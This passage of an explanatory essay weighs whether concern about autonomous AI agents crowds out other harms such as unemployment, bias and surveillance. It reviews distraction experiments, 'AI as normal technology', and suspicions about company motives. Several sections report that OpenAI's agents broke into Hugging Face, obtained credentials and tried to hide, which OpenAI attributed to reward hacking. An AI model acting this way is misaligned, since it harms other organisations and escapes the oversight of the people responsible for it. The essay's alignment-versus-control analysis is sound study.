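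*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this argument and a related one, points out that gradual accounts assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. But progress could be interrupted, because AI companies need customers with money and governments that let them build data centres. Mass unemployment could cut their sales, or lead voters, while they still have the power, to elect a government that taxes or restricts AI. Defenders of the argument can answer that businesses and states would keep buying AI from one another, and that no country would want to stop while its rivals continued. They would still need to explain why the political reaction to a gradual process would come too late.

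## Does attention to autonomous agents crowd out other harms?

An attack like the one on Hugging Face makes headlines more easily than a fall in junior hiring or a gradual loss of human influence, because it happens on particular days. Some critics argue that stories about agents draw attention away from other harms. In their view, lawmakers, editors and funders have limited time and money, and spending it on agents escaping control leaves less for unemployment, discrimination, surveillance and the power of a few companies. They add that AI companies benefit from these stories, because a product that might escape human control sounds very powerful.

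The complaint predates today's agents. In 2016 Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned in *Nature* of a "blind spot" in AI research. After the open letter and the extinction statement of 2023, criticism came from others besides Gebru and her co-authors. *Big bang, low bar* cites an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee later said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. That paper adds a complaint from the global South that wealthy countries worry about future suffering while ignoring suffering that already exists.

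The complaint returned in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Amodei's call for a slower pace. The commentators who made it were not all saying the same thing:

- **Attention:** Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warned that people who blindly believe predictions of extinction will miss real risks, such as economic upheaval. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called such talk "highly convenient" for executives, at a time when Americans across the political spectrum were turning against data centres.
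- **The danger itself:** Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, simply denied that it is coming. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, argued that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, which is what Bostrom's orthogonality thesis denies. He worries more about people using AI against one another.
- **Overconfidence in AI:** Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that overstating what AI can do has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready.
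- **Whose opinion counts:** Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that the industry has set the terms of the debate. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how the news decides who is an expert.

Whether autonomous agents are dangerous is a separate question from whether attention to them crowds out other harms. A parliament could spend too much time on agents even if they are a serious danger, and an imaginary danger could fail to draw any attention away from other harms.

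### Do frightening headlines distract readers?

Political scientists Hoes and Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim about attention in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran the experiments in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3.

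The experiment divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about harms AI already causes, and a third about its benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that their tone would not vary between groups.

Participants then rated different outcomes of AI. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI was capable of causing an outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. The headlines about existential threats worked as expected, raising AI's perceived capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of the immediate harms should have fallen compared with the control group:

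| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The last column shows how likely chance alone would be to produce a change at least that large, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a figure below 0.05. Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to distraction, but only the first has a figure below 0.05.

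The exception is the fall in perceived impact in Study 2, which narrowly misses the cutoff. Study 3 was larger and didn't reproduce it. Its reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a large distraction effect among its participants unlikely. Unlike in Study 3, half of the participants in Study 2 were British and each participant rated only one statement of each kind, so the fall could be real in some settings. Still, Hoes and Gilardi are right that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

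People in every group in Study 3 also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. In a University of Zurich statement, Gilardi concluded that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstates what the experiment shows when it calls the claim that existential risk distracts from immediate harms "simply not true". Participants could rate everything highly without giving anything up, whereas a person who has one evening a week for politics must choose. Reading five headlines once is also very different from reading about AI danger every day for a month. And in 2024 the threat was hypothetical. News that agents have broken into a real company might affect people differently, although the polls of September 2026 found worry about both jobs and control.

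### Legislatures, newsrooms and budgets

A larger problem is that the experiment studied individuals, while much of the objection is about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike descriptions of AI, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not show what happens to agendas, funding and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

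Suppose a parliamentary committee holds 12 hearings a year on AI, six on jobs and six on discrimination and surveillance. After an attack by rogue agents, the chair gives four of the 12 to agents, so the other subjects lose a third of their hearings. Every member may still rate discrimination as nine out of ten for importance, so a survey would not show this loss. But if the attack makes AI so prominent that the committee gets time for 16 hearings, the other subjects keep all 12.

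Attention to autonomous agents seems to crowd out some other harms but not all of them. The clearest case of displacement is the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which dropped subjects such as bias and privacy but kept the labour market. Frontier risks therefore mainly displaced the subjects raised by critics of biased and intrusive software.

The evidence from legislatures is more mixed. In California, SB 53 evidently didn't prevent further regulation. The governor vetoed the first bill on automated decisions about workers about two weeks after he signed SB 53, which could have looked like crowding out, but the state later adopted a narrower ban. In July 2026, the EU postponed duties including many that protect job applicants and employees, while the rules for the most powerful models stayed in force. Worry about agents is an unlikely cause, because the European Commission proposed the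 delay in November 2025, citing late technical standards and the burden on business.

The news studies described earlier found far more coverage of social harm and misuse than of AI escaping control, but they end in 2024. A newer count of articles wouldn't test Bender's complaint, which is about who gets quoted. Prospect's example is a BBC interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, said that a probability of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable". The presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." To measure how common such interviews are, researchers would have to record which experts appear in the news and how often anyone challenges them.

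Funding for research on existing harms has grown alongside fear of catastrophe. In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for AI that serves workers, consumers and communities. In October 2025 a similar coalition announced $500 million over five years. Some money may still have been displaced, since foundations might have pledged more without the competing worry about catastrophe. They might also have pledged less, if talk of catastrophe drew them to AI in the first place.

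Campaigners who fear a catastrophe may have a reason to talk about jobs. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. Concern rises more in response to messages about losing work, damaged relationships or mental health. If campaigners act on this, their fear of losing control of AI will bring more attention to employment, though perhaps only to the parts that help their case.

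### Who put the knife in the robot's hand?

Another objection is that talk of autonomous machines hides the people who make the decisions. The ethicist Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio made this argument long before the recent incidents. Their paper *AI Anxiety* calls the mistake "sociotechnical blindness", where people look at the program and overlook those who build, install and maintain it.

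Johnson and Verdicchio use the example of Omohundro's chess robot, which becomes a killer to avoid being unplugged. They ask who put the knife in its hand. To stab anyone, the robot would need an arm, sensors and software to control them, and people would have had to supply these or the means of acquiring them. They advise us to "follow the humans".

In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) think the word "autonomy" misleads people because, in a person, it suggests free will and interests of one's own. Their definition for machines is much more modest. A program is autonomous to the extent that it settles its course of action while running, from conditions around it and without human intervention. They don't count a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers as autonomous, even though it runs without help, because its programmer has settled every step beforehand.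 They compare it with a program that buys shares in the best company available. If two companies tie, one version asks its owner to choose, while another picks at random. The second version is more autonomous because it settles the tie without its owner.

On this account, unpredictability comes mostly from missing information and doesn't require a hidden will. The example given is a robot that waters all the gardens in a neighbourhood. Its owners bought it so they wouldn't have to watch it, and now that they have stopped watching, they can't say where it is.

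Their argument fits the Hugging Face attack quite well, since OpenAI's staff chose the tests and ran them without the usual protections. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, makes a similar case against the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote about the attack as the rise and fall of "agent civilizations", compared one agent to Alexander the Great, and described some as sacrificing themselves for the group. Olson objects that there is no evidence that the agents felt anything, and that the drama draws attention away from OpenAI's failure to act on warnings. OpenAI itself attributed the attack to "reward hacking", or cheating for a better score, and extreme persistence.

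She is right that none of the important facts require the agents to have feelings, but leaving out the agents' behaviour would also mislead people. People supplied a computer, a goal and a flawed barrier, but nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target or gave the agents its passwords. The agents obtained credentials along the way, so the question about the knife has a less reassuring answer for software than for a chess robot. Johnson and Verdicchio allow for this, writing that "inadequately bounded AI can go out of human control" and that switching it off will be more disruptive as people come to depend on it.

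Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), which relays an article from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, uses this argument to criticise calls for more government authority over AI. It says that OpenAI's engineers saw the model exploiting a weakness and chose not to intervene. OpenAI gives a less damning account, in which staff failed to grasp the warning signs. Neither account supports the case against regulation. Governments regulate airlines and chemical plants largely because people make mistakes, and failures by OpenAI's staff would likewise be a reason to impose duties on the company.

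### "Normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who expect AI to affect jobs gradually, also want attention on people and organisations. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reject both utopian and dystopian accounts that treat AI almost as a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They see AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they don't think this requires drastic policy.

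The incidents of 2026 tested this view, and the AI as Normal Technology project responded with a 13,000-word essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. It distinguishes alignment, which changes the model to make it less likely to choose harmful actions, from control, which puts limits and monitoring around the model. Safety researchers mostly interpreted the incidents as alignment failures, while security specialists blamed companies for skipping basic precautions.

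The essay largely sides with the security specialists. It argues that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that the next dollar would do more good spent on control than on alignment. It also argues that these methods must keep improving as agents become more capable. It recommends investing in research into better controls, in turning existing research into usable tools, and in changes inside companies so that staff use them. It also argues that the law should make AI companies liable for what their agents do.

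The essay admits that proponents of the original position had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast abilities could improve in a particular field such as cybersecurity. The mistake about precautions seems the most serious, because if safety depends mainly on how companies run their systems, they have to run them carefully, and OpenAI had not done so.

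According to the essay, other parts of the position have held up better, including the prediction that dangerous behaviour would become visible gradually, since the agents were caught while they were still bad at hiding and far from causing serious harm. That is true of the known cases, but there may be others that investigators haven't found. OpenAI took months to discover some of its June incidents, even though the agents were bad at hiding.

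Before the incidents, critics had objected to comparing AI with older technologies. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) argues that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the labour market will probably still be recognisable in 2035, but expects AI to change what it means to be human more than any earlier invention. The first criticism matters more for control, because an engineer can calculate the load on a power line, but OpenAI couldn't have calculated that its agents would attack another company to learn how a test was scored.

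Narayanan and Kapoor's approach would reduce the competition for attention between agents and other harms, because liability and better management don't require anyone to decide whether superintelligence is coming. A company that is liable for its agent's break-in could also be liable for its agent's discrimination. The approach would help less with unemployment, because the system may have done what its owner wanted without breaking any law.

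### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Writers on the left and the right suspect that AI companies gain from frightening people. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) describes the warnings as "steeped in marketing lingo" and says the rhetoric may be propping up share prices. Il Foglio's *Why we won’t die buried under a mountain of AI-generated paper clips* (2026) says it is highly likely that AI entrepreneurs care more about raising their valuations before going public than about humanity's wellbeing, though it grants that calling the risk zero would be dishonest. In *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped* (2026), the conservative columnist Strom says the companies want to form a cartel to protect themselves from financial collapse.

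Lennard acknowledges that AI shares fell during the September warnings, whereas investors should have welcomed the warnings if they were marketing. A few days of prices prove little, especially as neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet gone public. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* gives a better reason for doubt. It concludes that if the warnings were "a marketing attempt", they were "a massive failure", because the companies needed fast growth to justify their valuations and prepare to go public, and the warnings led politicians to call for hearings and pauses.

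A cartel would want rules that burden small rivals more than large ones. SB 53 does roughly the opposite by exempting smaller developers from publishing a safety framework. Strom's suspicion is more plausible for Amodei's proposal that companies coordinate how fast they move. An agreement among the leading firms to slow down would limit competition between them whatever their motives, and the public would need a way to check that safety was the reason.

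The companies' conduct supports both readings. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, and GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, so Hindustan Times is unfair to them when it remarks that AI companies keep calling for a slowdown but never seem to follow through. These decisions delayed the companies' work and probably cost them money, and a company that was only advertising would have had little reason to make them. But OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and state attorneys general were demanding answers, so OpenAI could have acted out of concern for its own legal position.

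The release of Astra two days after its Critical rating is also ambiguous, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the rating was a warning or an advertisement. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* notes that the agreement between Altman, Amodei and Musk also drew suspicion, because they had usually disagreed about regulation.

The companies' changing emphasis gives Lennard's charge some support. In September, after AI executives had softened their predictions of job losses, several of them spoke loudly about losing control of AI. Talk of a future catastrophe might suit them better than talk of layoffs, for which voters could blame them now. But job losses had been slower than some executives forecast, and agents had broken into other companies' systems, so an honest executive might have changed emphasis in the same way. In September,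 Anthropic also published its scenarios for large job losses.

Employees have different interests from their employers. Big Technology points out that people who leave AI companies and speak out can get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but says this doesn't invalidate their warnings.

The charge of self-interest therefore matters more for some claims than for others. Readers don't have to trust OpenAI's motives to believe that agents attacked Hugging Face, because Hugging Face reported the break-in before it knew whose agents they were. Forecasts of extinction depend much more on the judgement of people inside the industry, so critics have good reason to ask who the forecasters are and what they stand to gain.
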